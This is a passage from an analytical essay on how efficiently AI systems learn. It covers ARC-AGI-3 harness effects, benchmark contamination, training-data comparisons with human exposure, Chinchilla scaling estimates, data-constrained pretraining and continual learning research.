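The two well-known scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings. Astra got 62.7% on Standard at maximum effort and 99.9% with the adapter at high effort, a lower setting. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% on Standard and 98.6% with the adapter. At high effort, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above its best Standard score. There should be little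 hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so much of the gain may come from keeping the record of the game itself.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general features that are available to every user. An experiment with Duke University shows why he objects to such harnesses. Researchers built one while looking at three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Some of the skill behind the 97.1% score came from the people who designed the harness.

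The adapter is different because its features are general and Astra's score comes from private games. It is also closer to the conditions for the human testers, who kept their train of thought between moves. The 99.9% score is probably the better one for comparing Astra with people. The Standard score is still useful for comparing companies and for testing whether a model can identify what information it will need later.

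Comparing scores across harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. Sol also has a score of 38.3%, from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That is almost five times 7.8%, not three times, so the two figures probably don't cover the same games.

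### Practice, eyesight and cost

Developers can prepare a model for ARC without seeing the private tasks. Programs can check the answers, so a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the reasoning that worked. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. The Foundation's prompts represent colours as numbers and don't mention ARC, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, the same colour code ARC uses. This is good evidence that ARC material was in its training data, but it doesn't show how much it helped.

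Cognizant's experiment shows how well a network can do on ARC-AGI-1 through practice alone. The network had only 75 million parameters and trained from scratch on ARC puzzles, with a design that preserved the grid's two-dimensional layout. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, and training and producing the answers together took little more than four hours on one chip. The network is not a general learner, and it scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Specialized systems can also score well on ARC-AGI-3. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the Foundation's competition on it with 72.56%, and competition entries are built specifically for the test.

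The Foundation made its private games deliberately unlike the 25 public ones, so practicing on the public games is less useful. But it can't stop developers from training on games of the same general kind. Opus 5 was the first model in the table whose developer could have seen the format well before finishing the model. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers these results consistent with training on games of this type, though his test can't show what Anthropic did.

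Human testers also had practice, from a lifetime of handling objects and, for many, presumably from playing video games. A fair test can therefore allow learners to have relevant experience, but it matters how far the new task is from that experience, and nobody has a good way to measure this for a model whose training data is secret.

Low scores may also have reflected poor perception. A person sees a picture, while a language model may receive 4,096 numbers and have to work out which of them form an object. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) takes this view in its subtitle, "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". The Foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 received the games in the same format when it scored 97.1% with the Duke harness. However, that harness let the model run code to extract and transform information from earlier frames, which could have made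 up for weak perception. If perception was the obstacle, the early scores understated how well models could learn, and some of the later rise came from better perception rather than faster learning.

Models also cost much more than people to play the games. Astra's 99.9% came from a set of 55 games that cost $18,817 to run, or about $342 per game. The Foundation paid people about $13 per game they attempted, before small bonuses for finishing. ARC Prize also estimates that electricity equal to the energy the brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra needed little experience of each game but a great deal of computation. That expense matters for whether such a system is worth using, but much less for whether it can learn. Costs can also fall fast. According to Alberto, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90% on the first two versions of ARC at very little cost per puzzle.

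### Learning from a manual

ARC rules are compact, and the player discovers them from examples or by acting. At work, people more often have to learn from a long document. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test this. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents or collections of material. Experts wrote the material so that models could not rely on what they had learned in training. They invented the legal system of a fictional country, altered real facts or chose very obscure subjects. A model tested without the material solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

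The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, solved 21.1%. Models did worst when they had to infer a law from data or work within a simulated environment, averaging 11.8%. More reasoning helped only a little, since GPT-5.1 still solved 21.2% at low effort.

One task gave the model the manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and told the model to skip the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but the alternative it wrote left out the required request for airspace and didn't specify which drone should fly or where. The response met two of the four criteria, so it failed.

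This strict grading may understate the quality of the answers, because a task has 16.6 criteria on average and an answer must meet all of them. A model that met each criterion independently with a probability of 92% would pass only about 25% of such tasks. GPT-5.1 could therefore have learned most of what it needed in many of the tasks it failed. Among its failed answers, 35% broke format instructions, which is partly a separate problem from failing to learn. But 55% ignored something in the material and 62% misapplied something (an answer can do both). In an airspace request or a legal case, omitting one rule can make the rest of the work useless.

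The main results cover ten models and no people, so they don't show how far models fall short of a careful human reader. The models also date from 2025, before the large gains on ARC-AGI-3. Dou and colleagues found that a newer model isn't always better at this; GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%.

### People and models on the same problem

Lee and colleagues, who developed the sleep method, write that a substantial gap in sample efficiency remains between people and models learning in context. The study they cite, *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026), measures something slightly different. It examines how people and AI agents improve while working on a single problem for a long time. The problems have no known best answer, and each submission gets a score that can always be improved.

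They rated the best solution so far on the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. This gives a natural baseline for a system that learns nothing and just keeps starting afresh. Suppose one side makes *n* independent attempts and the other makes *m*. The best of all the attempts is equally likely to be any one of them, so the odds that it belongs to the first side are *n* to *m*. In Elo points,

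advantage = 400 × log₁₀(*n*/*m*)

Ten times as many attempts therefore always add 400 points. A system that learns from its earlier attempts should gain more than that.

Liu and colleagues ran four agents on 14 problems, with a budget of 100 million tokens each. Several beat the baseline at first, but in the pooled results all had fallen below it by the end. They then studied the leading entrants in programming contests that lasted 10 to 14 days, and found that these people's improvement accelerated when plotted against the logarithm of time. In one contest, they could compare people and agents by elapsed time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 improved quickly and then levelled off within three days, while the ten best people kept improving and eventually overtook both.

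This is evidence that people build up an understanding of a hard problem over days in a way those agents did not. It isn't evidence about how many examples each side needs, because nobody gave them equal numbers. The human curve is probably also somewhat too flattering, because choosing contestants from the top of the rankings favours those who improved late, and because these were expert programmers, not typical people.

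ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to a matched test, since people and models both play the same games for the first time and the score depends on how much they interact with them. *ARC Prize 2025*, the Foundation's report on the previous competition, predicted this would be the first formal comparison of their learning efficiency. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human median excludes people who failed the level, which makes it harder to beat. But Astra could keep written notes, while the human testers had no scratch pad.

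### From games to jobs

Near-perfect scores on private games are strong evidence that a current model can work out unfamiliar rules from little experience. Blind search wouldn't explain these scores, because the Foundation rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries, and because wasted actions would have lowered the score. These scores support the third premise of the case for AGI much better than the older few-shot tests did.

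How far the ability extends is less clear, because success on one version of ARC has been a poor guide to success on the next. ARC Prize's *Results* gives Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%. The harness may explain part of the drop, but anyone who treated ARC-AGI-2 as a measure of fast learning in general would have expected these models to do much better at the games in ARC-AGI-3. Treating ARC-AGI-3 that way could lead to the same mistake. The Foundation is working on a fourth version, which Faisal says will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

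ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed mechanics and definite goals. Most take a person minutes to finish, and the next level appears as soon as the player wins the current one. A new employee, by contrast, may have to absorb hundreds of pages of procedures, wait weeks to find out whether a decision was right, and agree with other people on what counts as success.

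## How much data training needs, compared with people

The models that play ARC-AGI-3 about as efficiently as people had first trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Some critics of scaling think this matters more than the game scores, because if a system needs that much data for its basic skills, there may never be enough data for all the others.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming they hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a million-fold difference.

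At 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day, a person would take in 210 million words, or 280 million tokens, by age 18. Among open models, Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 54,000 times as many, and Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, 130,000 times as many. The hourly figure is probably too high, since it implies nearly 12 million words a year, and Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) estimated that children under four hear a few million words a year from adults. The ratio has grown since GPT-3, which trained on 225 billion words, about a thousand times the 210 million estimated for a person.

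These ratios compare how much text models and people received, not how much they needed to reach the same level of skill. A language model learns far more facts than any person does, and nobody knows how much text it would need to learn only what a typical 18-year-old knows. Comparing their loss can't settle this either, because, as Gwern Branwen points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, although it is much worse at most tasks.

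Comparisons on a single skill partly avoid this problem. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) says that AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional who had spent 16 hours a day on the game from birth to age 35 would have played for 23 years, so by these figures people learn it more than 2,500 times faster. The 60,000 years may be too high, because AlphaStar's published training speed (12 set-ups for 44 days, each producing about 25,000 new game steps a second) implies about 13,300 years, which lowers the ratio to about 600. But the human figure is deliberately exaggerated, and AlphaStar also began by imitating 971,000 human games, both of which mean the ratio should be higher.

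### Senses and genes

Language is a small part of what a person takes in. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a child's optic nerves deliver more than 1,000 terabytes by the age of four, compared with 20 terabytes for ten trillion tokens of text. His figure for the optic nerve is probably too high. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second. Both eyes see much the same scene, so a reasonable figure for the pair is 12 million. At that rate, a child receives about 300 terabytes by age 12, which is still more than the 80 terabytes in a training set of 40 trillion tokens at two bytes per token.

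But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Branwen argues that most sensory input is redundant, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen, and that an image contains about as much information as a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the figure is 100 billion, a training run on 30 trillion tokens still uses 300 times as many.

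Blind and deaf people provide better evidence. Vision makes up more than 99% of sensory data by Steven Byrnes's rough estimate, yet people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else at things that don't require sight. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and are still fully general intelligences. This is a strong reason to doubt that people learn quickly because they see and hear so much. Sensory experience may still matter, because a blind child has hearing, touch and a body to explore with. Byrnes also points out that if we count what people see, we should count the images that models train on.

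Evolution might have done some of the training in advance, but Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold the weights of a trained network. It has about three billion base pairs with four possible values each, so it can store at most 750 megabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. He thinks evolution supplied something more like good training settings and good goals for learning. Genes can also supply some finished skills, since some prey animals can walk within hours of birth, but Branwen notes that human babies need more than 5,000 hours before they can crawl.

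A few hundred megabytes of good design could still save a learner a lot of data, though nobody knows how much. This reply therefore helps explain human learning, but it doesn't make current models more efficient. Developers would still have to find an equivalent design.

### Whether a larger network would close the gap

Larger networks learn more from each token. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, while Patel guesses that frontier models have about five trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, which is uncertain, models may need so much data only because they are too small.

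The Chinchilla equation lets us estimate how much size could help. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted it to more than 400 training runs at DeepMind:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from finite data.

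Training takes about 6*ND* operations. With a fixed budget, a developer who increases *N* by 1% must therefore cut *D* by about 1%. The best division of the budget is the one where such a swap no longer changes the loss, which means that

*a* × *A*/*N*ᵃ = *b* × *B*/*D*ᵇ

Call the data term *Q*. The parameter term is then (*b*/*a*) × *Q*, and the two add up to (1 + *b*/*a*) × *Q*. If *N* becomes infinite, the parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow to (1 + *b*/*a*) × *Q* without raising the loss. Since the data term is proportional to 1/*D*ᵇ, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

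(1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*)

With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, this is about 8.5. Patel gives it as roughly ten.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 245 of the data points from a graph in the original paper, repeated the analysis, and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants make the saving slightly smaller.

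| Fit | *E* | *A* | *a* | *B* | *b* | Saving in data with infinite *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |

On the corrected figures, an infinitely large network would need about 4 trillion tokens to match a compute-optimal model trained on 30 trillion. That is still about 15,000 times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood. Making the model 20 times larger, to match the number of synapses in the human brain, would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about four.

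However, the derivation assumes that the developer divided the budget in the best way for training, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers deliberately train a smaller model on more text, because text is cheap and large models are expensive to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 7.5 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the corrected equation, an infinitely large model would reach the same loss with 86 billion tokens, 175 times fewer. Part of the smaller model's apparent inefficiency therefore comes from the choice to train a smaller model on more text. But 86 billion tokens are still about 300 lifetimes' worth.

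### How far to trust the equation

The training runs behind the equation used models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. An infinitely large network trained on only as much text as a child gets is far outside that range. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, but that is a different problem from training a huge network on very little text.

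The closest available evidence is discouraging. Five of the recovered runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of the larger models among them had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar computation. Besiroglu and colleagues left these five out of their main fit and found that they were the only runs the equation described badly. Counting each synapse as a parameter, a brain with 100 trillion synapses and 280 million tokens would have about 0.000003 tokens per parameter.

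Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, identified a specific fault. Because the equation simply adds the two terms, it implies that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens should lower the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. They tested five model sizes with four amounts of data, tuning the settings separately each time, and found that the benefit of more data grew with model size. They proposed a formula that ties the terms together:

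*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*ʳ + *B*/*U*^(*r*/(1+*a*)))^(*a*/*r*)

where *U* is the number of different tokens, not counting repeats, and the other letters are newly fitted constants. When they used the smaller datasets to predict the results for 400 million tokens, the typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form.

So the factors of 7 and 8.5 are rough. But the new formula also has a term that still depends on data when *N* is infinite, so it doesn't support the idea that size alone could replace the missing data. Byrnes accepts that a brain could in principle be like an enormous language model, which would explain both its efficiency and the absence of AGI so far. He rejects this explanation for other reasons, including that brains keep learning throughout life and that cortical circuits look nothing like transformer layers.

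### Training on one lifetime of text

Both formulas describe particular training methods, and a better method could shift the whole curve. Developers had little reason to look for one while new text was plentiful. But according to Kim and colleagues, the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%.

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text again. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which about four passes through the data were nearly as good as fresh text. Further passes gave useful gains up to about 16 passes and no gains after 40.

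Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate for a person growing up. With standard settings, more passes over the text or more parameters eventually made the model worse, because it memorized the text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was 3.75. They then increased weight decay, which keeps the weights small, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Every increase in size then helped, and the trend pointed to a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

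Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still. Each model picks up different patterns, so the averaged predictions have fewer errors than a single model's. The extrapolated loss for infinitely many models of infinite size was 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach. The best measured result, from five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

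Running a group of models takes a lot of compute, but this is avoidable. Kim and colleagues had eight models write new text and trained a single model on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model was one-eighth the size of the group and kept 83% of the benefit.

Later work has added to these gains:

- Xu and colleagues also trained their models to predict the next token when random parts of the preceding text were hidden. This makes memorization harder and was worth about 1.3 times as much data.
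- Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, used 100 million tokens. By their estimate, an earlier recipe reached its best loss of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ operations and then got worse with more computation. By adjusting the training settings to the size of the model and averaging several models, they reached 3.27 with the same computation and just under 3.20 with ten times as much.
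- The research company Q Labs, in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), claims a tenfold saving. It reports that a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion.

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters, which its organizers round to 100 million by age 13. Ordering the training material from easy to hard, as parents do when teaching children, made little difference in the competition.

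Developers can also make new training data from existing data. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write one document when given a related one, and added its output to the training data. This produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much real text. Training data doesn't have to be language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes models trained first on grids whose cells change according to hidden rules. Training on 160 million tokens of this data helped the models learn language afterwards more than 1.6 billion tokens of additional web text did.

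Several of these improvements came from little more than tuning settings that everyone had left alone. The measured savings range from about 1.3 to 10 times. Multiplying them by the 8.5 from the Chinchilla equation would be wrong, because they already include the gains from larger models and groups of models. The experiments are also small. Kim and colleagues found similar savings up to 1.6 billion tokens, about one ten-thousandth of the text a frontier model uses.

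Like the sleep method, most of these techniques save data by using more computation, which suggests that training a data-efficient system would take a lot of computation. But Byrnes guesses that the right algorithm could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. These experiments can't rule that out, because they all use ordinary deep learning.

### The catapulting proposal

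Branwen thinks the experiments should go much further in the same direction. In his view, current models memorize so well that they learn only a collection of shortcuts, while people forget most details and so have to find the underlying pattern. He proposes training a network with more than ten trillion parameters, perhaps more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words of very varied text. The learning rate, which sets how far each step of gradient descent moves the weights, would repeatedly rise and fall. The periods of high learning rate are meant to "catapult" the network out of solutions based on memorization until it reaches one that generalizes, as in grokking.

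He suggests trying this on arithmetic first. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and check whether the new training schedule makes performance on them improve faster with scale. They could then look inside the network for a genuine method of calculation, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

Branwen reports no such test, and the proposal remains speculation. The work on small datasets supports one part of it, since very large models benefited from strong measures against memorization. But those models improved gradually and had at most a few billion parameters each. Branwen also expects a catapulted model to look like a failure until late in training, so a researcher who stopped early would learn very little.

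### Prior knowledge and imagined practice

When an adult learns something quickly, much of the necessary learning happened years earlier. Dubey and colleagues (2018) showed how much this prior knowledge matters by changing the graphics of a simple platform game. In the normal version, players could see that ladders were for climbing and spikes were dangerous, and they finished in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects, players took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random. A reinforcement learning program on a smaller version of the game was mostly unaffected, because it started without this knowledge.

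It is therefore fairer to compare an adult with a pretrained model learning from its prompt than with an untrained network. The gap in how much data they need is then much smaller.

Programs can also learn from little data, without any background knowledge, by practising on their own predictions. One part of the program, called a *world model*, learns to predict what each action will lead to, and the program then tries out many actions inside those predictions instead of in the real game. EfficientZero V2 (2024) learned 26 Atari games this way, with the equivalent of two hours' play on each. On a scale where the human baseline is 1, its average score was 2.43 and its median 1.29. Huge wins in some games raised the average, but the program beat the baseline on only 15 of the 26. In Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, it got 100 points against a human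 score of about 70,000.

Dreamer 4 (2025) used a world model to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft, a task that takes thousands of correct decisions in a row. It learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without practising in the game itself. In a separate test, it learned most of what actions do even when only 100 of those hours included keyboard and mouse records. This is evidence against Bouchard's claim that AI can't learn from video in anything like the way it learns from text, although only within one game.

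Byrnes doesn't think imagined practice closes the gap between programs and people. AlphaZero played 40 million games of chess against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the rest, he argues, the 40 million would still be important for understanding how it learns. People have to imagine their games too, which takes time they could spend learning from the world. Counting only real experience therefore makes a program look more like a person than it is. But for a developer with plenty of computers and few examples, real experience is the right measure. The larger obstacle is that nobody has yet demonstrated a world model that covers the range of tasks language models handle.

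Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that self-driving companies have used at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. Part of the reason may be that the network has to fit in the car, which limits its size. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each, or about one parameter for every 3,000 synapses in the brain.

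Byrnes agrees that comparing the teenager's hours of practice with a company's entire dataset is unfair, but he argues that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on games, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He assumes that someone would have done this already if it were possible, since it would be far easier than what the companies do now. A defender of scaling can answer that the resulting network would be too large for a car, but nobody has trained one to find out.

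### The data for each added skill

Patel's best argument is that models still need far more data than people to learn new skills after pretraining. Even if trillions of tokens only make up for what evolution and childhood give a person, a trained model should then learn a new skill from about as little data as an educated adult needs. Instead, he writes, developers pay hundreds of experts per skill to produce examples and write grading criteria, while an educated person can learn another programming language without 100 professors. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

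This avoids the objections about senses and genes, but Patel bases much of it on job advertisements from companies that supply training data. These advertisements show what developers buy, which may be more than the minimum a model could learn from. Kim and colleagues gave a pretrained model further training in mathematics. With standard settings, 73 billion tokens raised its average test score from 24% to 39%. Eight models trained more carefully on 4 billion of those tokens reached 41% when their outputs were combined. So developers may be using many times more data than they need. But 4 billion tokens is 14 times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood, and these tokens covered one subject that was already in the model's pretraining data.

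For some skills, the data may not exist. Bouchard's example is psychotherapy, where privacy rules make recordings of sessions so scarce that professors struggle to find any for their students, who need far fewer than a model would.

Patel thinks inefficient training can still pay off for common office tasks, because a developer pays for it once and can then use the trained model in billions of sessions. Such training is much less worthwhile for a task that only one company does, or one that changes before anyone has collected enough examples.

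## Keeping what was learned from one experience

A student who learns some Hungarian on Monday still knows part of it on Thursday, but a language model that works out the rules of a new game from its prompt loses them when the session ends. What it learned exists only in the keys and values that its attention layers stored for the prompt. The software then discards these, so the next conversation starts without them.

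Developers can carry the learning over by keeping the old text in the prompt, by saving notes and adding the relevant ones to later prompts, or by changing the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers all of these with one equation:

(θₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*(θₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Here θ is the weights, *s* is whatever the harness stores outside them, *e* is the new experience, and *U* is the learning procedure. Longer contexts and notes change only *s*, while fine-tuning changes θ.

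### Longer contexts

The simplest method is to never end the context. Several models now accept one to two million tokens, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. At 2,000 words an hour, the rate behind Patel's estimate of human language input, an employee hears and reads about two million words, or 2.7 million tokens, in six months of work. That isn't far beyond current limits. But an agent also produces text as it works, and Liu and colleagues gave theirs 100 million tokens for a single problem.

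Long contexts also take a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is 327,680 bytes per token, or 328 gigabytes for a million tokens, compared with 140 gigabytes for the model's weights. All users can share the weights, but each long conversation needs its own keys and values. Newer designs use considerably less memory.

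Models can also use a long context badly. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel quotes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's explanation that performance may drop if a developer trains a model on short contexts and then runs it on longer ones.

### Notes

With notes, the harness saves text in files or a database, then later searches for the pieces that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. *CLIN* (2023) describes an early agent of this kind. It did simulated science tasks, such as growing a plant, and wrote down lessons after each attempt, while its weights stayed the same. On repeated attempts at the same task, it beat an earlier note-taking agent by 23 percentage points, and its notes raised the score on its first attempt at new tasks by 13 points.

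*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes two uses for notes. They can let an agent resume interrupted work, for which a complete log of commands and file changes may be enough. They can also help with new tasks, which is harder because someone or something has to decide which lessons apply.

Notes that help an agent with one kind of problem can hurt it on another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports that an agent's average performance on a code-repair test rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when it saw only the notes stored for the kind of problem it was working on. In 27 further comparisons, separate notes scored on average 0.063 higher than a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than a memory that was never updated, so the shared memory did slightly worse than the one that was never updated.

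### Catastrophic forgetting

Changing the weights would store what was learned in the model itself, but it can also destroy what the model knew before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to a number and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it rapidly lost the first.

A model with two weights is enough to show why learning a new task can erase an old one. Suppose its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The first task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and the weights (1, 1) do that. The second task is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Gradient descent on the second task raises *w*₁ from 1 to 3 but doesn't change *w*₂, because *x*₂ is zero. The model now outputs 4 on the first task. The weights (3, −1) would solve both tasks, but reaching them requires lowering *w*₂, which training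 on the second task alone doesn't do.

Training on a mixture of old and new examples fixes this, and developers often do it. For a large model, though, it means going back over a lot of old data for each update. Another remedy, from Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

λ Σ *Fᵢ*(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ᵢ*\*)²

where θ*ᵢ*\* is the old value of a weight, *Fᵢ* estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that matter little for the old tasks can then move freely.

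Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the old weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition might be the product of a 4,096-by-8 table and an 8-by-4,096 table, which together contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. Transformer reports that LoRA works for small updates but not for larger changes in skill. Biderman and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off in programming and mathematics, where LoRA usually learned less than full fine-tuning but also forgot less.

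It isn't clear that scale reduces forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues (2022) found that larger pretrained networks forgot less, mostly in experiments on images, but Luo and colleagues (2023) found that forgetting got worse as language models grew from one to seven billion parameters.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the problem is "totally curable". In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he bases this view on the ideas behind his group's continual backprop algorithm, which repeatedly resets a few little-used units to random weights. The main published experiments with the algorithm address a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network that has learned many tasks in a row gradually loses the ability to learn new ones. They also used networks far smaller than a frontier language model.

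### One example in the weights

A model can retain information from a single example in its weights. Jeremy Howard and Jonathan Whitaker noticed this in 2023 while fine-tuning a language model on multiple-choice science questions, and described it in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* Training software records the loss on each question just before using that question to change the weights, so the first pass measures loss on new questions and the second measures loss on questions the model has trained on once. The loss dropped sharply at the start of the second pass. If training on a question once had little effect, the loss curve would have continued smoothly from one pass to the next.

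Howard and Whitaker considered a software bug as an explanation, but concluded that the model was probably memorizing questions after one exposure. Their report was informal, and the drop shows only that the model did better on questions it had already seen, not that it could use the facts in them.

A model can also forget what it has learned. Chang and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented facts into a model's pretraining data. The probability the model assigned to the right answer rose after each exposure, then decayed as training continued on other text.

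Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, on one mathematics problem. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,200 problems gave the same score. The problem asks for the wind speed that would produce a certain pressure on a sail, and the hardest step is calculating the cube root of 2,048. The answer key listed 12.8, but the correct answer is 12.7.

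Wang and colleagues estimate that 29 of the 37.6 points gained came from learning to present answers in the expected format rather than from better mathematics.

One problem is also not one experience, because the model attempted it many thousands of times. The training method needs those attempts. It has the model answer the same problem several times and adjusts the probability of answer *i* in proportion to

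*rᵢ* − average reward

where *rᵢ* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If three of eight answers are right, each of those gets 0.625 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.375. With a single attempt, the average equals the attempt's own reward, the difference is zero, and the model learns nothing.

Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, then asked how much the rewards themselves had taught. They trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500:

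| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 |
| One problem only | 26.0 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics. Shao and colleagues traced its effect to a feature of the training algorithm that limits how far probabilities can move in one step. This limit tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. This model often reasoned by writing out computer code, and its answers tended to be better when it did. After training, it reasoned this way more than 90% of the time, up from 65%. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked the habit, often gained nothing from spurious rewards.

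The test problems may also have been in the model's pretraining data. When Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. The one-problem result is therefore good evidence that a little training can draw out a skill the model already has, but poor evidence that a model can gain a new skill from one example.

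### Facts that work in only one direction

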